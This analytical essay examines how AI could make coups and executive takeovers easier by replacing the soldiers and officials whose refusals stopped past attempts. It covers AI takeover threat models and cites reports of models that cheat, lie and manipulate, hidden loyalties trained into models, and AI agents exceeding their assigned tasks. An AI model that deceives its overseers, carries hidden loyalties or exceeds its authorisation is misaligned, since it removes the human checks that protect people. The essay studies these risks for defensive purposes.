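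In the United States, Brazil and South Korea, some of the decisive refusals came from the president's own side. Pence and Raffensperger were Republicans, Bolsonaro had appointed the commanders who turned him down, and 18 of the 190 lawmakers who voted to end martial law belonged to Yoon's party.

But all three attempts failed, and looking only at failures makes refusal seem more dependable than it is. In July 2021 President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament under an emergency clause in the constitution. Soldiers barred the speaker from the building, parliament held no vote there to reverse the suspension, and Saied has ruled since.

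### Which protections depend on people refusing?

The effect of AI would depend on how much work a government has handed over to it. At the first level, assistance, people still carry out each step and AI makes them faster. At the second, delegation, AI systems run whole administrative tasks under a few supervisors. At the third, autonomous force, machines can guard a building or detain a person without soldiers or police. Assistance is already common in government and delegation is beginning, but no state can yet replace its soldiers with machines.

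| Protection | How far it depends on people refusing | What AI could replace or bypass | What AI leaves in place | Deployment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Almost entirely | Guarding buildings, detaining people | Public anger at the use of force | Autonomous force |
| Civil servants | Heavily | Handling records, permits and payments | Legal rules on who must sign | Delegation |
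| Prosecutors | Heavily | Preparing cases after staff resign | Judges and juries who must accept the case | Assistance |
| Courts | Partly | Officials who carry out rulings | The power to rule an act unlawful | Delegation |
| Legislatures | Partly | Soldiers who would keep members out | Members' votes | Autonomous force |
| Local governments | Partly | Local staff, if central systems do their work | Separate elections and legal powers | Delegation |
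| Press | Partly | Censors and monitors | Outlets beyond the state's reach | Assistance |
| Voters | Little on polling day, heavily afterwards | Propaganda and campaign staff | The ballots | Assistance |

Autonomous force would weaken the protection soldiers provide more than any other, but soldiers are probably the last protection a government could do without. Clearing a parliament full of lawmakers and staff without a massacre is much harder than flying a drone over a border, and a massacre might turn the rest of the country against the leader. But some of the people who can block a military operation work at desks. Software could have handled the helicopters' flight request in Seoul, and whether it approved the flight would have depended on who wrote its rules.

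Civil servants are more exposed to automation in the near term. Park needed one official to enforce exit bans and another to find prison space, and both tasks are mostly looking things up and changing records. Officials also obstruct by delaying, for instance by asking for a written order or a legal opinion. An automated system does not delay unless its designers tell it to. Control of the payment and record systems may matter as much as the loyalty of the staff.

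The threat of mass resignation worked at the US Justice Department partly because Clark would have taken over a department without its senior lawyers. AI that could prepare filings would make losing them less damaging. Even AI that only assisted lawyers might matter, because a small loyal group could do more work with it. But the resignations would still have caused a scandal, and a judge would still have had to accept the department's arguments.

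Courts and legislatures would keep their formal powers even if a leader automated the executive branch, but they depend on others to carry out their decisions. Many officials obey court orders because they could be punished for contempt, and that threat would not deter an AI system running a benefits programme. A legislature is hard to bypass without force if it can meet and has a majority willing to act, but a leader does not need AI to bypass one that lacks such a majority.

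Local governments protected the US election because the states run their own counts. A president who wanted to automate those counts would first have to take them over, either by getting new laws passed or by openly defying the existing ones. In Brazil, a national electoral court organises the vote, so the country lacks this protection. But the court is independent of the president, and it announced Bolsonaro's defeat on the evening of the vote.

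The protections that AI can already affect are the press and the voters. Yoon's decree put all media under military control, yet television and phones showed the soldiers arriving and helped bring a crowd to the Assembly. Software can do much of the censorship and propaganda, but the government's opponents can use it too. Voting does not depend on anyone refusing an order. In Brazil and the United States, voters had already rejected the president, and their decision took effect because other people were willing to enforce it.

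If AI had only assisted the presidents, all three attempts would probably have failed much as they did. Delegating tasks to AI would have removed some of the delays, but each president would still have faced people he could not replace. Only AI that could use force autonomously would have let Yoon do without the soldiers who hesitated.

### Why civilian control cuts both ways

Under civilian control, generals learn to obey the elected government. This restrains them, but it also makes them more likely to obey an elected leader who is breaking the law. The soldiers who flew to the National Assembly were following orders sent down the normal chain of command by a president using a constitutional power. Most of the resistance came later, when officers learned that the operation was aimed at lawmakers.

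Yoon's bodyguards went further and blocked his arrest. When anti-corruption investigators came to his residence with a warrant in January 2025, the Presidential Security Service kept them out with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The service had also practised forming human chains and put up barbed wire, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*. The Supreme Court ruled that none of this was legitimate security work. Twelve days after the first attempt, the investigators returned with far more police, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested Yoon.

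Tunisia's army had a strong reputation for professionalism and staying out of politics, which may help explain why it carried out Saied's orders. Brazil's army had a much weaker record of deferring to civilians and had governed the country from 1964 to 1985. Its commander felt entitled to judge the president's plan and rejected it. The same independence allowed the navy's commander to consider joining in, and it gave the rioters of January 2023 some reason to hope for a coup. An army protects democracy when it puts the law ahead of any individual. Until a leader gives an unlawful order, outsiders can't easily tell such an army from one that simply obeys whoever is in charge.

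Automation makes the problem harder because someone must decide in advance what the machines will do. An officer who receives an order of doubtful legality must decide whether to obey before any court has ruled on it. South Korea's lawmakers needed two and a half hours to reject martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had lacked legal grounds for it. Machines programmed to obey the president until a court ruled otherwise might have cleared the Assembly in the meantime, but machines that refused every order of uncertain legality could leave a country defenceless in a real emergency. A narrower rule could forbid certain acts, such as using force against the legislature or detaining its members, unless a second branch of government agrees. Machines could follow this rule without settling constitutional questions, though a leader who controlled the software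 could still remove it.

### Checks on leaders have weakened without AI

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg combines the judgements of thousands of experts into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. Nord and colleagues report that the United States' score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone it fell by 24%, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy but as an electoral democracy, which has free elections but weaker legal limits on those in power. Worldwide, V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic, and 74% of people live in autocracies.

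Most of the decline in American democracy has occurred outside elections. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, and its measure for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Its experts now consider Congress unlikely to investigate illegal or unconstitutional conduct by the executive. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, and Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. Congress kept its formal powers, but the president's own party controlled both chambers and made little use of them. Election scores stayed stable, but V-Dem updates most of them only in election years, so the 2025 index still reflects the 2024 vote.

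The main criticism of V-Dem's method is its reliance on expert opinion. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that general pessimism about democracy leads experts to mark down their own countries, and that more objective indicators show little global decline. Researchers who work with V-Dem have tested for this bias and report no evidence of it, though they are defending their own project. A White House spokeswoman called the institute "blatantly biased", according to KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*. Freedom House, which uses a different scale, still rates the United States as free, although The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* describes its latest report as negative too. Both organisations report a decline, but they disagree about whether it has moved the country into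 a lower category.

Nord and colleagues also claim that the speed of the decline is unprecedented in modern history. V-Dem's steering committee, however, counts 36 larger one-year falls among 25,464 yearly observations since 1789, the largest in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The claim is better supported as a comparison with other elected leaders. By V-Dem's figures, Viktor Orbán took about four years to cause a similar decline in Hungary, and Erdogan about a decade in Turkey.

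A score cannot show whether a president could ignore an election result, but the changes since 2021 could affect who would refuse to help him. Nord and colleagues describe purges of officials seen as disloyal in several departments, including defence and justice, and the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. If the Justice Department's leaders were chosen for loyalty, another threat of mass resignation would be much less likely, with or without AI.

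### Would a settled democracy still be protected?

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argued in a September 2026 essay that AI could free rulers from depending on taxpayers, as well as on soldiers and officials, because the output of data centres could replace revenue from people's work. A government might then keep holding elections but have little need to bargain with the public. Ball was giving his own views, not OpenAI's.

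The point about revenue matters mainly after a seizure of power, because a leader who doesn't depend on taxpayers can survive strikes and a hostile public for longer. The nearest evidence is Svolik's finding that takeovers are more common in new democracies that are rich in natural resources, whose governments also depend less on taxing their citizens. Such wealth does not make a takeover inevitable, as Norway shows. Ball did not estimate when any of this might happen, and much of his essay is a research agenda.

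His reasoning supports a narrower claim, that being old and stable would not protect a democracy from an AI-enabled takeover. The argument has four premises:

1. Democracies have stopped leaders who overreach mainly because people refused to help.
2. AI could do the work of enough of those people.
3. AI would obey the leader where people would have refused.
4. The remaining institutions could not respond in time.

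The attempts in Seoul, Brasília and Washington are good evidence that refusal can stop a leader, but whose refusal counted depended on the rules. Raffensperger could frustrate a president because American states run their own elections, and Korean lawmakers could end martial law because the constitution let them do so by simple majority. AI would not abolish those rules, so a leader would have to break them openly or change them first.

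Replacing soldiers with AI would probably be slow and visible, because armies take years to buy equipment, legislatures vote on the budgets, and journalists can report on the contracts. This is the usual objection to the premise about replacement, but it is weaker for office work, where AI can arrive as a routine software upgrade. A workforce can also shrink quickly. Nord and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 300,000 federal employees left the US government in 2025, though this doesn't show that AI took over their work. Visibility may not help much if each purchase has a sensible justification. Once the systems are in place, control of them could change hands far faster than they were introduced.

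Dividing power among many bodies protects a country by forcing a leader to capture them all, but only if those bodies do not all depend on the same supplier or the same party. Trump lost the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232 and needed to overturn the results in at least three states he had narrowly lost just to reach a tie. If three states each had an independent one-in-five chance of giving way, the chance that all three would do so is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If a leader could overturn all three results by capturing one system they shared, the chance would be as high as the chance of capturing that system.

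The premise about obedience is the weakest, because developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders. Some of the refusals in Seoul would be easy to automate. The officer who held up the helicopters was applying a simple rule, that a flight needs a stated purpose, and software could do the same. Colonel Cho's decision to stop reinforcements would be harder to automate, because he had to understand what his orders were for. If every copy of a system reliably refused unlawful orders, automation could make a takeover harder than it is now.

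The answer depends on who can change the AI system's instructions and whether its limits hold under pressure. Ball pointed to the recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks without their operators' authorisation. Such agents are a poor safeguard, but they would also be a risky tool for a leader who needed exact obedience.

Defenders of democratic institutions can argue against the premise about response time that courts and legislatures can use AI too. AI could help a small legislative staff search government records for irregular orders, or help judges handle hundreds of urgent cases. Much would depend on whether their systems were as capable as the executive's. Better tools would not have helped enforce the Korean warrant, which failed until the guards stood aside, and they would not make a loyal majority in Congress more willing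 to investigate.

Courts would also need a way to enforce rulings against automated agencies. The law could require the agencies' AI systems to comply directly with valid court orders, even if the president objected. In the United States, Congress would do best to pass such a law before agencies depend on these systems, since a president who already controlled them could veto it.

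## Are the countries that build the most advanced AI exposed first?

Plotters can only use AI that they can get hold of. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, so those two countries might face the danger of an AI-enabled coup before anyone else. Yet no army has ever taken power in the United States, and none has in China since the Communist Party won the civil war in 1949.

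The countries that build the most advanced AI may be exposed first because AI can replace a plot's key helpers only once it is good enough to do their work, and the first systems that good will probably appear in a few American and Chinese firms. The leaders of those firms and their governments will be able to use the systems before other people can. The American and Chinese armed forces are rich and compete with each other, so they will also be among the first to hand work to machines. If this is right, there will be a period when an AI-enabled coup is possible only in those two countries. How much that matters depends on how long the period lasts.

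### How capable does AI have to be?

Plotters need help with very different jobs, such as breaking into a computer network, running a ministry whose staff have walked out and holding a city's streets. AI is unlikely to become good enough at all these jobs at the same time.

AI has come furthest in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic was describing its own new model, Claude Mythos, but the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, also thought that keeping it from the public sounded necessary. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, he noted, including some in every major operating system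 and web browser, but finding such flaws is still a long way from controlling an army.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that a swarm of AI models outside anyone's control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He thinks AI is about to speed up AI research, which could soon produce billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports that the host summed up Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

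Christiano is worried about AI that acts for itself, so his forecast applies only partly to human plotters. A system that could overthrow a government on its own could presumably do it for someone else, if it took orders. But Christiano also argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate, and that nobody has a dependable fix. If he is right about both, a president who seized power using one of the first systems capable of a coup might then lose it to the AI. Developers would have to make an AI both very capable and reasonably obedient before it could carry out a coup for someone, and making it obedient could take longer.

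Other observers are less sure about the dates. In November 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on accelerating AI research, and many people shortened their forecasts in response. Zvi's newsletter *AI #194* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now treats runaway improvement in 2027 as his baseline scenario. Zvi thinks people have changed their minds too much. He advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life mostly normal.

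The AI capability needed for a coup probably differs between states. A plot against a government that depends on one presidential guard might need much less help from AI than a plot against the United States. Even if the most capable systems appear first in America, a weaker and more widely available system could already be enough for a coup elsewhere.

### Who can use the best systems first?

Frontier systems come from a few firms in two countries, but it is much harder to show that those countries are exposed first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new models within about two weeks in November 2026, and no firm had a large lead. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another. While rivals stay this close, one company's leaders can do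 little that a rival's leaders couldn't also do.

A company can still withhold a model from the public for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic instead gave a preview to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The partners used Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations.

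For eight weeks, about 50 outside partners had a hacking tool that the public could not get. This is the clearest example so far of exclusive access. Anthropic's use of its position probably made a coup harder. Many of the flaws were in software that parliaments, courts and election offices also run, so fixing them protected institutions that never had access to the model.

But Anthropic decided who counted as a defender. It says it worked closely with the US government, though the public had no say in the choice of partners. A less scrupulous company could have kept such a model for its own use, and outsiders would have had trouble finding out. If the company had consulted only the president's staff, the government might have learned of weaknesses in its opponents' systems before the opponents did.

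### What happened when a company refused the Pentagon

Governments want early access too. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over the terms of that access while negotiating a $200 million contract. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", even in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

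When the talks failed, the Trump administration told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Urwin (2026) calls an unprecedented step against an American company. The label barred the government, and firms doing business with it, from using Anthropic's products on government projects. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March, finding that the Pentagon had probably violated the company's rights to free speech and due process (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

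In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* adds that she accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security. But she found that the evidence pointed to retaliation, and that little of it suggested Anthropic might sabotage its own model. Observers expected the government to appeal. Anthropic was also fighting a second designation, under a different law, in a federal appeals court in Washington.

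The two uses Anthropic refused are also the ones that would help a takeover most, because they would let a leader act without soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. For a few months, a private company therefore acted as a veto point, although no constitution gave it that role.

A company's refusal is a weak check because the government can buy from a competitor. If a president needed one supplier and three firms could meet the need, all three would have to refuse. Limiting a contract to "all lawful purposes" would not offer much protection either, because an order can be carried out long before a court decides whether it was lawful, as the night of martial law in Seoul showed. Until the court ruled, the executive's own lawyers would interpret the contract.

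The digital rights group EFF argues in *Judge rules DoD unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic* (2026) that the ruling does little about a larger problem. Because Congress has not passed adequate limits on surveillance, Americans' protection from it depends on whether companies choose to help the government. Judge Lin's ruling protects a company that refuses, but it would not stop one that agreed.

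### How long does the lead last?

Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a few people can keep a capability to themselves. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated a lag of about three months. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

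These estimates come from released models and standard tests, and they predate Mythos. Companies also use their models internally before releasing them, so the true head start is longer. If a firm's leaders had a model three months before any outsider, and open models caught up six months after that, the leaders would have nine months with a capability that only rival developers could match.

Nine months is long enough to carry out a coup, since Yoon's attempt in South Korea lasted six hours. It is much too short for most of the preparation, such as re-equipping an army or weakening the courts. A lead of several months would be most useful to plotters who were nearly ready and needed help with planning or hacking.

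A hidden loyalty that a company executive builds into the next generation of models could also be enough. Building it in might take one round of training, and it would persist in those models after competitors caught up. Open models would not remove it either, although researchers could use them to help search for it.

An executive takeover is slow, but a leader could keep an AI lead of a few months throughout one. If a president always had the newest systems and the opposition always had six-month-old ones, the president would have better advice in every dispute for years. The faster AI improved, the larger this advantage would be. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, systems six months behind would manage tasks about a third as long as the president's systems could. If it doubled every two months, they would manage tasks only an eighth as long.

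Two groups with the same model can have AI workforces of very different sizes, because running more copies takes more computing power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that many people expect the leading projects to be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. An opposition party could download an equally capable model but have only enough computing power to run a few thousand copies. It could probably use them to check a suspicious decree, but it could not watch every department at once.

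Theft could also shorten the lead. Christiano thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent the theft of very powerful systems, and Zvi's account of the podcast names China as the likely thief. A stolen model would give the Chinese government what American firms had, perhaps within days, but American courts and journalists would still lack access.

The spread of models also limits the argument that the countries building the most advanced AI are exposed first. Once an open model can do what a plotter needs, plotters in many countries have it, and the United States is no longer more exposed merely because it developed the technology. Plotters there would be using the same tools against its courts, Congress and state governments that plotters elsewhere could use against much weaker institutions.

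### Will the richest armies automate first?

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that physical force is much harder to seize than many people in AI safety assume. He once commanded a US military company and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

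The American armed forces have more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People guard and operate most of this equipment, which is not connected to the internet. Most drones that the military calls AI-enabled have human pilots and use narrow software rather than frontier models. Even the larger attack drones need a crew to load and launch them.

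Steckler also expects the military to change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that each obstacle could be overcome on its own, but he thinks it very unlikely that all of them would be. The chance may be higher than he thinks if one event could weaken several obstacles at once, as a major war could by loosening budgets, regulations and old habits.

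An AI that turned against its makers would have to defeat or deter the military from outside. A president or a general starts from inside, with lawful authority over troops, and needs most of them only to stand aside. The size of the American military is less of an obstacle to such a leader, also because soldiers stationed far away, at a base in Japan for example, couldn't defend Congress on the night of a coup.

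Steckler's evidence is still a strong objection to the idea that autonomous force will soon make a coup possible in the United States. If the equipment needs crews, plotters need the crews to cooperate, and any crew member could refuse. AI that helped human plotters with planning or persuasion would face fewer of these obstacles. Steckler lists persuading or threatening commanders into standing down as one way AI could take over, and human plotters have usually won in much the same way.

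Rich armies may not be the first to automate. Ukraine and Russia have adopted drones quickly because they are at war, and neither builds the most advanced AI. Narrow software can guide a drone to its target, so a country could automate much of its fighting without a frontier model. The pressure to replace soldiers depends at least as much on danger and a shortage of recruits as on having a leading AI company at home.

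The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful purposes" suggests that it wants to be free to use frontier models widely. Much of that use would be office work on intelligence, planning and logistics. The American military might therefore automate its staff work years before its infantry, and so lose people like the officer who delayed the helicopters in Seoul.

### Can governments police their own AI firms?

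A company leader who wanted to seize power would have to overcome a government with far more resources. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1% of the world's output, while the largest national economies produce many times that. The state also has police and prosecutors, and it can forbid a company to sell a product.

The American government used some of these powers against Anthropic in 2026. Besides the Pentagon's designation, the Trump administration froze the company's top models in June, according to a headline in The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026). Anthropic was releasing new frontier models again by the autumn. The government can seriously disrupt a leading developer at short notice.

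The US government's routine supervision of AI companies is much weaker than its power to punish them, and that power is of little use if the government doesn't know what the companies are doing. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord that Trump called morally binding. Görgen (2026) observes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The same week, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

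In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discussed a scenario in which one company's AI improves so quickly that the government fails to keep up, and the company's executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. This would require a far larger lead than any firm had in November 2026, and a government that noticed too late or hesitated to act.

A government strong enough to stop a company can also force one to cooperate. If the president is the plotter, he or she can blacklist a firm to punish it for refusing to help. In the Anthropic case, a court checked this power, but the company had to sue and the final ruling took about half a year. Meanwhile, other suppliers could see the consequences of refusing.

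### The estimates of November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post of 26 November that links to Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government play a part in more than half of that total. On the two likeliest routes, a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

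These figures mix gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, such as a total smaller than the sum of its routes, but it does not add evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures. They are best read as one person's careful opinion.

The estimates also assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) arrives this century, and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was an even chance of both would get about 12% from these scenarios, before adding the chance that a few people take control in some other way. But Christiano's warning describes a world in which nobody has solved alignment, so the two sets of probabilities can't simply be combined.

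Control of the future is also different from a coup. If an existing dictator outpaced the democracies in AI, a few people could end up controlling the future without illegally removing anyone from power at home. The partnership between a president and an AI company is much closer to an executive takeover. A coup in a small country would not count towards the 23% if it left the rest of the world alone. Nor would a seizure of power by a junta of 30 officers, because the group would be too large, however much it controlled.

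Other definitions would give different numbers. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a small group gaining enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched. A ruling party's inner circle of 200 could meet that definition but would fall outside the 23%.

The estimates are weak evidence that frontier countries are exposed first. Both of the largest routes run through governments with access to leading AI, but that result was almost inevitable because the question was about control of the whole future, which nobody could achieve without the most advanced AI. A plotter in one country needs only enough capability to overcome the people and institutions there. The ranking of the routes is more informative. If nonplus is right that a government can usually restrain a company, the main threat in a frontier country is whoever commands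 the government.

### How do the United States and China compare?

American firms lead in capability, but China places fewer legal barriers between its leaders and the systems that Chinese firms build.

| Step in the argument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reaches the threshold | Probably first, because its firms lead | Probably some months later, unless it steals a leading model |
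| A few people control access | Company leaders, with several close rivals | Company leaders, but the party can demand access |
| The government gets early use | By contract or pressure, and firms can sue | By instruction, with no independent court to appeal to |
| The military automates early | Ambitious plans but slow change | Ambitious plans, and an army that answers to the party |
| The state can restrain firms | Yes, though its routine oversight is weak | Yes, with few legal limits |

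China's government has shown how quickly it can restrain a powerful company. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology firm, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. It would have been the largest listing in history. A Chinese executive who tried to use AI against the party would face a government with fewer legal constraints than the American one, so the danger from company leaders acting alone is probably smaller in China than in the United States.

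Chinese firms have published many of their best models for anyone to download. As long as they do, a Chinese official who relies on those models has no exclusive advantage over foreigners, although the state can still restrict what its own citizens use. The party could order firms to keep their strongest systems private, and would have good reason to if those systems became useful for hacking or weapons.

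China's leader needs a takeover less than an American president would. China removed its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping already commands the army through his position in the party. But he still depends on officials. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government struggles to act without explicit direction from Xi. Some officials withhold bad news from him and others invent good news.

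AI could help such a leader check his officials' work and govern with fewer of them, which would weaken their remaining hold over him. It would help less if it relied on figures from frightened officials. Because Xi already holds supreme power, this gradual shift would not look like a coup. A rival inside the party is the more obvious plotter, and the possibility of such a coup depends on who controls the party's own systems.

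An American president has more to gain from AI than China's leader does, but faces more obstacles to using it. He would need systems from companies that can refuse him and win in court, and those systems would have to be running in departments that Congress funds. American AI might be seven months ahead of China's. That lead is too small to settle the order, because forecasters disagree by years about when AI could replace a plot's key helpers. Which country is exposed first would depend more on how quickly each government put such systems to work and on whether anyone other than its leader could change the systems' instructions.

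## Does running government on software and AI make it easier to seize?

Software lets a handful of people do work that used to take a whole ministry, so a plotter who controls the software may need far fewer helpers. Software can also record every action, which makes abuse easier to detect and prove. Governments choose between designs that favour one effect or the other, mostly for reasons unrelated to coups, such as cost and convenience.

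### What would a plotter have to take?

Administrative rights are the power to change what a computer system does and who may use it. Someone who holds them for a tax database can alter entries and lock out the staff, and someone who holds them for a payment system can stop or redirect a ministry's money. It is less obvious how to capture an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks on its own, because one person may write its instructions, another may set its permissions, and a company may supply its next version.

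A record has force only because people act on it. If a usurper rewrote the land register overnight, the change would take effect only if courts and banks accepted the new owners, and the old owners would still have their deeds. Breaking a system is therefore much easier than governing through it, because an attacker needs access only once to delete a register, but ruling with it requires other offices to keep trusting it for months.

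Controlling records and money also does not give anyone command of soldiers. Battalions take orders from their commanders, and few commanders would change sides because a stranger had taken over the payroll. Money matters more once a coup is under way. In March 1920 mutinous troops put Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, in power in Berlin. Civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not release money without an authorised signature, and a general strike paralysed the city. Kapp fled after four days. If his men had held administrative rights over an automated payment system, they could have paid the troops without the bank's approval, though the strike would have continued.

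Outsiders also influence who controls a state's money. In August 2024 Libya's Presidential Council, based in Tripoli, tried to replace the governor of the central bank, Sadiq al-Kabir. Unidentified men abducted the bank's head of IT and held him for a day, and al-Kabir fled the country. The council's appointees got into the bank's headquarters but couldn't use its money normally, because foreign banks stopped dealing with it. The rival authorities in the east also shut down most of Libya's oil production. By the end of September the two sides had agreed on a different governor.

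### Who controls the systems in Estonia, India and the Emirates?

Estonia keeps its public data in many separate databases, which exchange information over X-Road, a system that Finland and Iceland also use. Public bodies connect to X-Road through security servers. If the police need an address, their server sends a signed request to the population register's server, which checks that the police system has permission and replies directly. According to Interoperable Europe's *X-Road*, each body decides who may see its data, both parties to an exchange keep time-stamped records of it, and courts can use those records as evidence.

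A central operator, the state's Information System Authority, decides which organisations may join. It also publishes the list of members and trusted certificates that every server relies on. It can see how members use one another's services, but it does not hold the data. If the central server fails, the others keep working until their own copies of the list expire, according to X-Road's technical documentation.

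A plotter who captured one Estonian ministry would therefore get that ministry's database and whatever other bodies had agreed to share with it. Capturing the operator would be more dangerous, because a hostile operator could vouch for impostors or cut off real members, but each body would still hold its own data. Estonia's identity system is more centralized. Most people have the same kind of state identity card, and when researchers found a flaw in its chip in 2017, the government had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their owners updated them.

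Estonia also keeps a backup in Luxembourg, where an agreement signed in 2017 gives it control of a data centre with the same immunity as an embassy. According to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, the centre can run the most critical services as well as store copies. Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg* lists the treasury's information system and the population register among ten priority databases there. Estonia's laws need this protection too, because they have no paper trail, as DW notes.

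Estonia designed its backup data centre in Luxembourg to survive cyberattacks and war, and it would probably help less against a coup. Luxembourg's officials cannot open the data, so they could not hand it to a government in exile. The Estonian bodies that the OECD describes as building, running and securing the centre all belong to the executive, so plotters who took over the ministries might get the backup as well. Some copies update in real time and others periodically (e-Estonia, 2020). A real-time copy would reproduce a plotter's changes almost at once, so the centre could restore the original data only if it also kept older versions.

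India's identity system, Aadhaar, keeps records on more than a billion people in a central database. The Unique Identification Authority of India, whose leaders are appointed by the central government, holds their fingerprints, iris scans and addresses and confirms identities for banks and welfare offices. The agency logs each identity check, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it could keep those logs for no more than six months. The limit makes it harder for a government to trace people's lives, but it also destroys evidence that investigators might need. The agency has data centres in two cities, and people can use other documents for many purposes. A plotter who controlled Aadhaar could make life very hard for selected opponents, but would still need police to arrest them.

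The United Arab Emirates plans to hand government work, as well as records, over to software. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that AI agents would take on half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that AI can already "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother, oversees the project. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI, which gives them little reason to be cautious.

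The UAE government launched its first AI agents in May to help with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). These agents assist human staff and are far from running the government on their own. In September the cabinet gained an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants, which analyse proposed laws, recommend decisions to ministers and monitor how officials carry them out, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The offices closest to the rulers have the highest targets. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs each aim to convert 75% of their work to AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

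On 25 November the UAE cabinet approved FedAI, a single platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents, with one gateway for access. The plan is to run at least 90% of the agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Every federal body must also connect its services to Mira, an assistant the public will use from March 2027.

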